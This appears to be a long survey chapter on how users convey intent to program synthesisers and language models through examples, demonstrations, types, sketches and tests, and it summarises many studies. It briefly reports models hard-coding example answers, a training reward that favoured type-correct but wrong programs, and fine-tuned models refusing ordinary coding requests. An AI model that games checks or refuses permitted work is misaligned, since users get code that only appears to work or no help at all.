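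Pu and colleagues tested the idea by asking 48 participants to communicate patterns on a 7×7 grid to two "robots", placing one symbol at a time. One robot was a literal listener and the other was pragmatic, and both chose from the same 17,976 patterns. Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols on average with the pragmatic robot, and 77% said it was easier to work with. Several said they had to mark empty squares to show the literal robot where a pattern ended, whereas the pragmatic robot could infer the pattern's size from its corners.

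A good ranking might achieve much of the same benefit. In a simulation, the pragmatic listener needed 3.34 examples on average, and a listener with a hand-written preference for simpler patterns needed 3.8. The simulated speaker also behaved exactly as the pragmatic listener assumed, which gave that listener an advantage.

The method originally required the software to go through every possible program, which is impossible in a large language. Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022) made it faster in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* by reasoning about different parts of a program separately. To their surprise, this approximation did better than the exact calculation on examples from real people.

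A bigger problem for everyday use is the assumption that people choose their examples carefully. Participants in the grid study had instructions to place a few symbols strategically, but someone filling in a spreadsheet may just start with the top row. Gulwani warns that users can't be expected to provide representative inputs at first. If "Ana Lopez" is at the top of the list, the program can't infer anything about what the user wants from the choice to start with her.

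### How well do language models do?

Language models can write programs in Python and similar languages, so they could in principle handle many tasks that FlashFill's language can't express. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) tested this by asking models for many candidate programs, discarding those that didn't fit the examples and choosing one of the rest at random. Models without special training did badly. Li and Ellis then trained an open model, DeepSeekCoder, on a large set of artificial problems. They had a language model write programs and inputs similar to a small starting set, then ran the programs to get the outputs.

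The trained model solved 82% of a set of text-editing problems, compared with 33% for FlashFill in Excel. A solution had to give the right output for every held-out input. At least one of the model's candidate programs was correct for 88% of the problems. So for about 6% of problems, the model found a correct program, but the random choice picked a wrong one that also fit the examples. For the other 12%, it found no correct program. Ambiguity therefore accounted for about a third of the failures.

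The trained model almost never succeeded on its first attempt and needed tens or hundreds of candidates. It also did worse on unfamiliar problems. A smaller version solved 76% of the harder text-editing problems after training on similar ones, but only 59% after training on an easier collection.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, studied what happens when a model gets more examples after a wrong guess. They tested six small models on 172 programming tasks. If a model's code fit the examples but differed from the hidden correct program, the researchers supplied new examples that exposed the difference. One task was to check whether the third of three numbers is the sum of the first two, starting from these examples:

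- 1, 2, 3 gives true.
- 10, 5, 2 gives false.
- 5, 2, 3 gives false.

A program that checks whether the numbers are increasing also fits, as does one that checks whether the first number is 1. If the model chose the check for increasing numbers, the next example might be 2, 3, 4 with the output false.

The best model, GPT-4o-mini, found the intended program within ten attempts about 31% of the time. When given the original prose descriptions and examples that people had chosen, it succeeded 90% of the time. Even vague or incomplete descriptions helped a great deal when combined with examples. Most successes came in the first round, before the model received any corrections.

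Some of the models' programs only stored the answers. For a task where the right program adds 17 to a number, one model wrote a separate condition for each of the three examples it had received: if the input is 17, return 34; if it is 35, return 52; if it is −21, return −4. FlashFill's preference for few groups discourages this kind of program, but Python allows it.

More examples also made it harder for the models to find any program that fit. GPT-4o-mini found one within ten attempts 55% of the time with three examples and 45% of the time with ten. Extra examples reduce ambiguity, but the program has to match all of them.

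The study probably understates how well examples work in practice. The initial examples were random, so they may have been less informative than ones a person would choose. An attempt also ended as soon as the code contradicted any example, so models could not fix the mistake, which may partly explain why so few succeeded in later rounds. Most of the tasks came from HumanEval, so the models may have seen the prose versions in training.

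In *PBE Meets LLM* (Zhang and Park, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o did better overall than two older systems at inferring how to transform tables from an example. GPT-4o was shown a table before and after a transformation and asked for a program to transform other tables in the same way. On average, 79.7% of its output was correct, compared with 57.1% for Foofah and 47.3% for Prose, which both search a fixed set of operations. Prose did best on its own collection of tasks, at 94.9% compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o. The best overall result, 86.3%, came from running Foofah first and giving GPT-4o several tries when Foofah failed.

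GPT-4o had trouble with ambiguous examples. In one, each row contained an item code, a number and an amount, and the output listed all the amounts in a single row. The numbers happened to be 1, 2, 3 and 4, and GPT-4o's program used them as positions in the output. The program crashed on the test table, where the numbers were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9. Copying the amounts in order would also have fit the example, and it would have worked on the test. Zhang and Park report that 87% of test cases failed in tasks with this kind of ambiguity.

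Another program produced the year 2065 from "2-Dec-65" in a table of authors' deaths. Zhang and Park attribute this to a lack of common sense, since the date had to be in the past. But the example also paired "6-Nov-62" with 1962, which was evidence for 1965 that the model failed to use.

All of these models are at least a year out of date, and current ones probably find more correct programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* presents one of the few recent results. Its method uses a language model to assign initial probabilities to different Python programs, updates them as examples arrive, and chooses the next input to ask about based on how much the answer should reveal. For instance, asking about "Ian McEwan" would help decide between the two surviving surname programs, while asking about "Vincent van Gogh" would not. On the CodeARC benchmark, this method improved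 accuracy for most of the models tested. Compared with a language model working alone, the largest improvement in accuracy was 22 percentage points, and the largest reduction in the number of examples was 10.5.

### What a model adds to the examples

A *prior* is a set of probabilities for different programs before the system sees any examples. The examples then rule out the programs that don't fit, and the relative probabilities of the others stay the same:

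P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) if the program fits every example, and 0 if it doesn't.

FlashFill uses its language and ranking in place of explicit probabilities. The language excludes most programs from the start, and the ranking chooses among those that remain. A language model replaces both with patterns learned from human code and text. Its training data includes many programs that split names, so it would probably choose the last word after a single example. It can also use facts that FlashFill's language leaves out. Li and Ellis show their model turning "NY" into "New York", and in Zhang and Park's tests GPT-4o could match languages to their standard two-letter codes.

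Unlike FlashFill, a language model doesn't keep track of every program consistent with the examples. It may write one plausible program without indicating that others also fit. Generating many programs and comparing their outputs can reveal some differences, but only between the programs the model produces.

A single example may also not show when a change should apply. *ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool that lets a teacher correct AI-written feedback on one student's program and then applies the same correction to other students' work. The teacher's edit shows what to change but not which other feedback needs the change, so the teacher has to check where the inferred rule applies. Other systems show previews and ask the user to confirm.

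A prior can't determine what a particular user wants if people with different goals would give the same examples. Suppose two users both type "Lopez" for "Ana Lopez" and "Ruiz" for "Maria del Mar Ruiz", but one wants "van Gogh" for "Vincent van Gogh" and the other wants "Gogh". A system with no other information has no basis for treating them differently, and if it gives them the same program, at least one will get the wrong surname. A better prior may favour the more common form, but the system needs more information from the users to tell them apart.

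## What does a language model learn from examples in its prompt?

A language model can also work from examples, called demonstrations, without writing a program. If a prompt contains "Ana Lopez" followed by "Lopez", "Maria del Mar Ruiz" followed by "Ruiz", and then "Vincent van Gogh", the model will probably continue with a surname. The user gets one answer at a time and has no code that would show whether the rule was "take the last word" or "take the surname". The model may not follow the same rule for the next name.

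This is *in-context learning*. A language model predicts how a text continues, and demonstrations set up a pattern that the continuation should fit. Training a model changes the billions of numbers behind its predictions. In-context learning changes none of them, so the effect lasts only while the demonstrations are in the prompt. Most experiments use tasks where the output is one of a few labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. If the demonstrations are inputs x₁ to xₖ with labels y₁ to yₖ, the model gives a new input x the label y with the highest probability

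P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x).

A language model can do well at labeling reviews without working out from the examples in its prompt how the labels relate to the inputs. If it already associates praise with the word "positive", it could label reviews correctly even if the examples were mislabeled.

### Do the labels have to be right?

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the examples in a prompt need correct labels by giving them random ones. They used six language models, up to the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, and 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, usually with 16 examples per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and the results were generally still better than with no examples.

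Other changes lowered performance more. When the researchers kept the labels but replaced the inputs with unrelated sentences, performance fell by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups they tried. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels in the usual way. Models shown only inputs or only labels did about as poorly as models given no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly convey what the inputs look like, which labels are available and how the two are laid out. The model already learned in training to connect a glowing review with "positive".

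*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), a reply published soon after, argues that averaging over datasets hid large differences between them. On a hate-speech dataset, the accuracy of the model GPT-J differed by as much as 80 points between all-correct and all-incorrect labels. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage-point increase in incorrect labels. Labels mattered least on tasks where the model did little better than guessing anyway, which makes sense because it had little accuracy to lose.

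Some of the original results came from a "channel" method, which measures how probable the review is given each label instead of how probable each label is given the review. The reply found that this method is less sensitive to wrong labels.

Random labels are a limited test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because they don't contain one. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a more direct test, in which the researchers flipped the labels so that every positive review was marked "negative" and vice versa. They still scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which means it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. Small models mostly kept answering according to the original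 labels.

The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which gave the model no hint about the task. Large models lost little accuracy, while small models lost much more. The large models must therefore have learned from the demonstrations how the labels matched the inputs.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Random labels give a model no better rule to follow, so relying on what it learned in training loses little accuracy. When labels are flipped, the demonstrations contradict its earlier associations, and large models were more likely to follow the demonstrations. But size doesn't explain all the results. Wrong labels had a huge effect on GPT-J in the hate-speech task, even though it is fairly small. The largest ordinary PaLM models scored clearly below chance with flipped labels, but Google's Flan-PaLM models, which had extra training on written instructions,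 never did.

Researchers still disagree about whether small models can learn flipped labels from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they can't when the labels have a strong ordinary meaning, while *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.2 billion parameters did. With a large model, examples have to compete with what the model would do by default, so a user with an unusual definition of "urgent", for instance, may be better off giving the category a new name.

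### When two rules fit the demonstrations

Wrong labels are mostly a laboratory problem. Users more often give correct demonstrations that happen to fit more than one rule. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, built a set of tasks with this kind of ambiguity. In one item, the model gets two labelled sentences and has to label a third:

| Sentence | Label |
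|---|---|
| The hawk is in the canyon. | X |
| The director is in the museum. | Y |
| The hiker is in the meadow. | ? |

If X means that the sentence mentions an animal, the answer is Y, but if X means that it mentions an outdoor location, the answer is X. The two demonstrations fit both rules equally well, so even a careful reader can't tell from them which rule is intended.

With an instruction that left out the category, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. When the instruction stated the rule, which was to output X for an outdoor location, people got almost everything right. The two best models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close, but the others still did poorly.

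People also infer some rules more readily than others. Some sentences differed both in whether they named a particular person and in whether they contained a negation, as in "Paul Atreides may not be in the film studio". When negation was the intended rule, every participant got the answer right without being told the category. The models showed no such tendency, so a person writing demonstrations might think a rule is obvious when the model is no more likely to infer it than the alternative.

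Further examples can also clarify which rule is intended. In a separate test, people and models labelled 20 sentences one at a time and saw the correct answer after each. Text-davinci-002 did better than the human participants, though worse than an ideal learner that identifies the rule as soon as the examples allow. The older davinci model did much worse, but it caught up after training on only 272 prompts with ambiguous examples. The same amount of training on unambiguous examples made no difference. Models therefore seem able to learn to use examples to choose between rules, and they may have improved at this since.

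After showing the models all 20 examples, Tamkin and colleagues also asked them which category they were using. The models could sometimes name the category when it was religious leaders or proper nouns, but they struggled with the others, including ones they were labelling well. Current models would probably give better answers, but a plausible description of a rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it on the next input. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises the possibility that models, like people, can learn rules that they can't put into words.

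In a more realistic example, text-davinci-002 wrote commands for creating storage on Amazon's cloud service. The prompt had two demonstrations, for Sato Tamotsu and Yuki Hashimoto, and both commands put the storage in a Japanese data centre. When the next request was for someone with a name such as Margaret Richards, the model sometimes copied the Japanese location and sometimes chose another, apparently because of the name. It switched much more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. Adding one demonstration that paired a name from one of these groups with the Japanese location almost eliminated the switching for other names from that group. But the user would have to notice the switching first, and a location is easy to miss in a long command.

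### Overcoming a model's default

Adding another example to a prompt doesn't always make the intended rule clear, because more than one rule may still fit all the examples. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 demonstrations that fit two rules, then tested them on inputs where the rules gave different answers. In one case, all the reviews labelled 1 were positive reviews of films and all those labelled 0 were negative reviews of restaurants. The label could depend on sentiment or on topic, so the label a model gave to a positive restaurant review showed which rule it was using. The models had a strong bias towards sentiment.

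The researchers then tried to steer the models towards the less usual rule in each pair, such as topic or length. They replaced the labels 0 and 1 with meaningful words, added an instruction, or added an explanation to each demonstration. They also tried replacing half of the demonstrations with ones that fit only the intended rule. The table gives the average share of answers that followed that rule, calculated from the reported changes:

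| Prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous demonstrations only | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Instruction naming the rule | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Explanation after each demonstration | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the demonstrations unambiguous | 65.5% | 51.6% |

In the last row, eight of the 16 demonstrations contradicted the model's preferred rule, yet text-davinci-002 followed the intended rule only about half the time. FlashFill would have discarded the preferred rule after a single contradiction. A language model weighs demonstrations against its defaults, so it can keep using a rule that the demonstrations contradict.

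How well each method worked depended on the rule. In one task, the usual question was whether one sentence implied another, and the alternative was whether the text came from a government document or fiction. Labels naming the genre raised the share of text-davinci-002's answers that followed the alternative from 28.7% to 95.5%. When the alternative was the relative length of the sentences, meaningful labels slightly reduced the share, from 27.3% to 22.8%, and an instruction raised it to only 34.1%.

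These experiments date from January 2023, and current models are likely to follow a plain instruction more reliably. The averages also include some odd rules that few users would want. Still, when the examples could fit both an ordinary rule and an unusual one, and the user wants the unusual one, it seems sensible with any model to say so in the prompt.

### Showing a style

Some rules are hard to state. Most people can recognise an email that sounds like them but would struggle to list what makes it sound that way. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested whether a few samples of someone's writing could take the place of such a list.

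Their method, DITTO, goes further than in-context learning by training the model on the user's samples. After a brief first round of training, the model writes its own responses to the same requests. DITTO assumes that the user's text is better than anything the model wrote, and that later versions of the model write better than earlier ones. These assumptions turn a handful of samples into a large set of comparisons, which DITTO uses to train the model further before repeating the process.

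The researchers compared DITTO with simpler approaches, including giving GPT-4 samples of an author's writing in its prompt. They took seven pieces of writing from each of 20 authors, ten who wrote emails and blog posts and ten who wrote news. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts was closer to the author's real writing.

They also ran a study with 16 people, many of them PhD students who had experience with prompting. Each participant chose four email-writing tasks and wrote two sample emails for each of two of them. The models then wrote emails for the other two tasks, and participants compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often each method won its comparisons with the others:

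| Method | Emails and blogs | News | User study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, request only | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, participant's own prompt | not tested | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, samples in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Ordinary training on the samples | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

Including samples in the prompt helped a lot compared with a request alone. Samples did only about five points better than prompts that participants wrote and revised themselves, which is weak evidence, with 16 people, that showing a style works better than describing it. DITTO's lead in the user study was statistically significant, even though it trained Mistral 7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4. Its lead over GPT-4 with samples in the emails and blogs test was not statistically significant.

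GPT-4's default style was hard to change with sample emails alone. Its emails kept using phrases like "hope this message finds you well", and varying the number of samples in the prompt didn't improve the results. Participants could edit GPT-4's drafts to make their sample emails, and often changed nearly half the text. These edits are useful evidence of what people wanted, and editing may be easier than writing a list of rules.

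DITTO had its own drawbacks. Training on seven samples took about 15 minutes, and the trained models sometimes lost other abilities. Some refused to write programs, replying "I have no idea how to write code." The researchers could avoid this by switching the training off for unrelated requests. Shaikh and colleagues also note that preferences shown this way often apply only in one setting. Two emails to a PhD supervisor may show how someone writes to supervisors but not to friends.

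### Do demonstrations still help newer models?

*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of working before they answer, and worked examples can make their answers less accurate. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested models trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using competition mathematics and difficult science questions. The demonstrations were relevant to each problem and contained R1's own reasoning, the same kind of text the models had learned from. Accuracy was still substantially lower than with the problem alone.

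These tests suggest that adding demonstrations to a request that is already clear can do harm. A competition problem makes clear what counts as an answer, so a worked example can only help with the method, which the model may already know. The tests don't cover demonstrations used to show a format or a tone, so they don't establish that demonstrations are bad at conveying goals.

The reasons for the harm are less certain. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) attributes it both to the length of the demonstrations and to their distracting the model from the problem. Using fewer demonstrations recovered some of the lost accuracy, and even high-quality material eventually hurt performance as it got longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) found that length was not the problem. Llama 3.3 70B scored 58.3% on a classification task without demonstrations and 55.9% with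 them. When the researchers left the demonstrations in the prompt but stopped the model from drawing on them at its final step, the score rose to 59.3%. This suggests that the demonstrations' content caused the drop, but the differences are small and come from one compressed version of one model.

Examples in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, and copying may be part of the reason. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) studied small models that take both images and text. In three of them, the first example alone caused 86–100% of the total drop in accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the models copying from it. A single example is too short for prompt length to be the cause. Larger models may be less prone to this problem.

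Demonstrations still help on other tasks. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), eight demonstrations raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5 2B on easy logic problems from 63.7% to 78.6%. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B had less room to improve and rose from 92.0% to 96.1%. With all eight demonstrations altered, the models scored about the same, at 79.8% and 96.4%. As in the random-label experiments four years earlier, most of the benefit seems to have come from something other than the details of each example.

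## How do types, sketches and partial programs narrow the possibilities?

When several programs fit a user's examples, FlashFill's ranking or a language model's defaults determine which one the user gets. Users who know how to code can also rule out candidates directly by declaring types or writing part of the program.

### What a type leaves open

For the remove-duplicates request, the type "a list of integers goes in, a list of integers comes out" rules out a program that returns a sentence. It still allows both readings of the request, and even a program that returns the list unchanged.

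Some types exclude far more. A function that must accept a value of any type and return a value of that same type can only return its input, provided it always finishes. The input could be of any type, even one not yet invented, so the function has no way to make a new value of that type. The Haskell consultancy Well-Typed (2015) proves this in a tutorial and also considers a function that takes two values of the same unknown type and returns one value of that type. Only two functions fit, one returning the first value and the other returning the second.

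Wadler (1989) showed in *Theorems for free!* that any generic type of this sort yields a theorem about every function that has it. A function from lists of any type to lists of the same type can reorder, repeat or drop elements according to their position, but it can't react to what they are, so it can't remove duplicates under either reading. A correct program must keep all five numbers in [1,2,3,4,5], but a function that does so without comparing elements will also keep all five in [1,2,3,2,4]. A programmer who chooses the generic type because it looks more flexible has excluded every correct program.

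These arguments assume that the function always finishes and can't inspect a value's type while it runs. Some everyday languages allow both exceptions.

### Adding conditions to a type

A *refinement type* attaches a logical condition to an ordinary type. Polikarpova, Kuraj and Solar-Lezama (2015), in *Program Synthesis from Polymorphic Refinement Types*, describe Synquid, a system that searches for a program that provably has a given refinement type. One of their examples is a function that makes n copies of a value:

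`replicate :: n:Nat → x:α → {List α | len ν = n}`

Read aloud, this is "replicate takes a whole number n, which is at least zero, and a value x of any type α, and returns a list of α values whose length is n". The symbol ν stands for the result. The elements must be copies of x, although the signature doesn't state this, because x is the only value of type α that the function has. If the user had written "integer" instead of α, a list of n zeros would also fit.

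Synquid builds the program in pieces and checks each piece against the type. It might first try returning the empty list and find that this has the right length only if n is zero, so that becomes one branch of the program. For larger n, it tries having the function call itself. The call must use a number smaller than n, because otherwise the program might never finish, so Synquid can discard n and n + 1 before it writes the rest of the branch. The finished program returns the empty list if n is zero and otherwise puts x in front of n − 1 copies of x. The search takes a fraction of a second.

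A data type's definition can also include a condition. A binary search tree, for instance, keeps smaller values to the left of each entry and larger ones to the right. Once the definition includes that rule, a user who wants a function to insert x only has to ask for a tree that contains the old values plus x. Synquid wrote a correct insert function within two seconds. Polikarpova and colleagues tested it on 64 problems, and it produced five different sorting algorithms, usually from shorter specifications than example-based tools need.

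For the remove-duplicates request, each added condition can exclude some of the remaining programs:

| Conditions so far | Keep one copy of each | Drop every repeated number | Return the list unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is a list of integers | fits | fits | fits |
| … no longer than the input | fits | fits | fits |
| … containing exactly the values in the input, ignoring repeats | fits | excluded | fits |
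| … with no value appearing twice | fits | excluded | excluded |

The length condition excludes none of the three, though it seems relevant. The next condition decides between the two readings. A user who wanted [1,3,4] could easily write it by mistake, because it seems to require only that the program not lose anything.

### Sketches and the counterexample loop

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a system that fills the holes in a sketch. The basic hole is an unknown whole number. The programmer also supplies a condition, often a simple but slow program that gives the right answers. In the smallest example, the sketch is y = x × __, the condition is y = x + x, and the system fills the hole with 2.

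Two pieces of software share the work. A solver proposes values for the holes, and a checker looks for an input on which the proposal fails. Suppose the sketch is f(x) = a·x + b, where a and b are holes, and the condition is f(x) = x + x + x + 1 for every x:

1. The solver starts with a single input, x = 0. The condition requires f(0) = 1, so b has to be 1, but a could be anything. The solver proposes a = 0, b = 1.
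2. The checker finds that the proposal fails at x = 1, where the program gives 1 and the condition requires 4. It returns x = 1 as a *counterexample*.
3. The solver now needs b = 1 and a + b = 4. It proposes a = 3, b = 1.
4. The checker finds no input on which this fails, so the loop ends.

Here the checker finds the inputs and the condition determines the outputs, whereas in programming by example the user has to supply both. A few inputs are usually enough to determine what goes in the holes. According to the project overview *Program Synthesis*, a single input rules out about 90% of the wrong candidates for ordinary sequential programs. At that rate, six inputs would reduce a million wrong candidates to about one.

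Solar-Lezama's hardest test was part of the AES encryption cipher, where the holes were tables containing 32,768 unknown bits. The loop took 655 rounds and a little over an hour. The resulting cipher ran less than 10% slower than a hand-optimised version.

The checker covers only inputs up to some limit. For most of the sketches with integer arithmetic, it tried the numbers from 0 to 8. The programs were also correct for larger numbers, but Solar-Lezama had to read them to establish that.

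The condition can also be too loose. One of Solar-Lezama's sketches is __·x + __·y + __, and the result must lie between 2x + y and 2x + y + 2. The first two holes must be 2 and 1, but the last could be 0, 1 or 2. The system picks 0 without showing the alternatives, so a user who cared which value was used would have to check the finished code.

### Giving a language model the right definitions

Language models can fill much larger holes, such as the whole body of a function. Types could help them by preventing code that doesn't compile or by conveying what the user wants. Test scores don't separate these two benefits, because a program that doesn't compile can't run and so fails every test, however closely it matches what the user wanted.

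*Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024) used types to find information for the prompt. In one task, a developer is writing an app for painting with emoji and needs a function that updates the picture after each user action. The function's type is (Model, Action) → Model, but the definitions of Model and Action are in another file. The definition of Action lists five things a user can do, including clearing a cell and filling a row. Without this list, GPT-4 invented plausible actions such as "Undo".

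A *typed hole* is a gap in a program for which the software knows the expected type. The researchers' system looks up that type, then the definitions of any types it mentions, and so on. It also finds existing functions that could help to produce a value of the right type, and adds their names and types to the prompt. The researchers wrote five small apps from scratch, so that GPT-4 couldn't have seen them in training, and had it attempt each one 20 times per set-up. They used Hazel, a little-known language designed around typed holes, and TypeScript, a popular one. The table shows the average share of tests passed:

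| What GPT-4 received besides the function's name, type and a one-line comment | Hazel | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Names and types of existing functions | 0% | 0% |
| Type definitions | 12% | 53% |
| Both | 48% | 73% |
| Both, plus up to two rounds of error messages | 76% | 80% |
| All of the app's other code, without error messages | 54% | 70% |

The zeros were almost unavoidable, since code with guessed action names can't work with the real app. Much of the improvement therefore came from making the code compatible with the app. The rounds of error messages helped more in Hazel, where GPT-4 made many more syntax mistakes.

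But the definitions also contained part of the goal. The comment in the emoji task doesn't mention filling rows, and a model can only learn about that requirement from the list of actions. Choosing the right definitions mattered too. When the researchers instead searched the code for similar-looking text, the search kept returning a piece of a to-do app that used the words "Model" and "Action". GPT-4 then often wrote a to-do app, and its average score in Hazel was 10%.

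Blinn and colleagues found that, even with all the relevant definitions, one completion cleared a cell by putting a heart in it. The app stores emoji as text, so a heart and an empty cell have the same type.

### Blocking code that doesn't type-check

A language model writes code one *token*, or short piece of text, at a time. In *type-constrained decoding*, software checks each token before adding it to the program and rejects it if no continuation could produce a program with valid types. The model then has to choose another token.

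Mündler, He and colleagues developed this method for TypeScript in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025). In one program, the checker stopped CodeLlama 34B from passing a number to a function that accepts only text. The model instead converted the number to text before passing it, which made the program correct.

Researchers tested type constraints on six open models, using two sets of short exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote programs from descriptions, the constraints reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, but the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5% on average. The results for Qwen2.5 32B help explain the difference. With type constraints, only 2 of its 636 HumanEval programs failed to compile, but about 18% still failed the tests, so most of the remaining mistakes were in programs without type errors.

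In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested the same six models and found that the constraints usually made results worse. At the least random setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 72.3% of the HumanEval problems with constraints and 82.3% without them.

A difference in method probably explains much of the disagreement. Mündler and colleagues used the constraints only to replace programs that had failed to compile without them. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraints to every program. The checker doesn't support all of TypeScript, so it blocks some valid code. It rejected 982 of 4,231 programs that the smallest model had written without constraints and that compiled normally.

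One of these programs was supposed to count palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. The model called isPalindrome, a function to be defined further down. TypeScript allows a function to be called before its definition, but the checker doesn't. With the constraints on, the checker blocked the rest of the name after the model had written "is", so the model completed it as "isNaN", a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The program compiled but counted the wrong things.

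The researchers also trained the smallest model, Gemma-2-2B, with a reward for passing the type check. More of its programs then compiled, but the share of HumanEval problems it solved without constraints fell from 35.7% to about 32%. Biagiola and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward, which favoured programs with correct types even if they did the wrong thing.

Constraints did help in an experiment with TOML, a simple configuration format, where the checker accepted all valid code. They improved results by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model but only 2.5% for one with 32 billion. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier. Stronger models make fewer type errors in short exercises, so they have less to gain, but Mündler and colleagues argue that the method could still help with harder tasks and with languages that models have seen little of.

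### Types and skeletons for coding agents

A coding agent can run a type checker itself and fix the errors it reports. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) described it as an open question whether this gives agents an advantage in languages with stronger type systems.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) provides some evidence from one company's codebase, based on the share of saved changes that were repairs. When the company used Claude Opus, repairs made up 41.7% of changes in TypeScript and 48.4% in Python, which doesn't require types. After it switched to GLM, a model it ran on its own machines, the shares were 63.3% and 86.8%. The gap between the languages was wider with GLM, as one would expect if the type checker caught some of the weaker model's mistakes before they reached the codebase. But the gap wasn't statistically significant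 with either model, and the company may have used the languages for different kinds of work. The count also doesn't distinguish repairs of crashes from repairs of features that nobody wanted.

Types can also constrain code that a model writes while a program is running. In *LACUNA* (2026), a program can call a model to write code that produces a value of a particular type, and the system checks the code against that type before running it. If the required type is a date, the check rejects code that produces a customer's name, but not code that produces the wrong date.

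A *signature* gives a function's name, inputs and result type, but not its code. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) found that models were better at writing programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, when the prompt included the signature as well as the problem, with the largest improvement for GPT-OSS-120B. The paper concludes that the main difficulty is often turning an informal description into the signature Dafny requires, rather than working out the program's logic. If so, the signature mostly helps with form, although it also settles what the inputs and outputs are.

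*Skeleton Coding* has people specify the structure of a whole program in a *skeleton*, an outline in code-like notation that lists the data types, modules and functions. The skeleton limits the AI agent to programs with that structure, and tests or examples then select among them. In a mathematical model of this process, a skeleton can exponentially reduce the number of tests needed to get an acceptable program.

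In experiments with four models and three benchmarks, the best skeletons reduced the average error on tests by 48.4%, compared with the best specifications of behaviour alone. This is stronger evidence than the compilation results that skeletons reduce misunderstandings, because the tests measured what the programs did. Skeletons probably also help the agent organise its work. In another experiment, adding one still reduced the error by up to 27%, even though the agent could run a complete reference program to find the right output for any input. The skeletons also narrowed the gap between small and large models by about half, which either benefit could explain.

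The evidence that types prevent malformed programs is strong, at least for older models and when the checker doesn't block valid code. The evidence that types prevent misunderstandings is weaker and mostly concerns types and skeletons that contain information missing from the prose. For example, a type called Action with five named options gives a model a lot of information about an app, but "a list of integers" is little help in explaining how to remove duplicates.

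### Who can write them, and what if they are wrong?

Many programmers write ordinary types every day, but fewer can write refinement types, which require them to express the goal in logic. *Symbolic Synthesis with Token-Level LLM Guidance* (2026) points out that language models can draft logical specifications from prose, but the user has to check that the draft means what they intended.

Programmers write sketches entirely in code, without a separate logical notation, but they still need a good idea of what the solution looks like. Polgreen (2019) notes in *Synthesis without Syntactic Templates* that templates for program synthesis are often hard to write, partly because many tools need the user to supply any constants in the solution. Solar-Lezama found that programmers easily forget to include a choice that the solution needs, and regretted that the work included no user studies of whether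 sketching makes them more productive. None of these forms is much use to people who can't program, such as the spreadsheet users FlashFill was meant for.

A mistaken sketch can at least fail visibly. The earlier sketch for removing duplicates was "keep each number whose count in the input equals __". If the user actually wants [1,2,3,2,4] to become [1,2,3,4], no number works, because 1 gives [1,3,4] and 2 gives [2,2]. The solver reports that it can't fill the hole, so the user knows something is wrong. The mistake may still be hard to find, because a partial program can be harder to debug than a finished one.

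If a developer specifies the wrong structure, a language model may write code that fits it anyway. Suppose a developer declares that a function takes a name and returns one customer, but the company has two customers called Anna Berg. An agent could point out the problem, or it could write a function that returns whichever Anna Berg comes first. The type checker would accept that function and reject one that returned both customers. A test with two customers of the same name would expose the mistake, but the developer would have to think of that case, and they missed it when they chose the type.

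## How do tests tell a coding agent what to build?

A test can give a coding agent the exact result its code has to produce. The agent can also run the test after every change.

### Kinds of test

A *unit test* checks one small part of a program, usually a single function, on an input someone chose. For the remove-duplicates request, a unit test might check that [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,4]. A *regression test* checks that something that used to work still does. Programmers often add one after fixing a bug, so it can't come back unnoticed.

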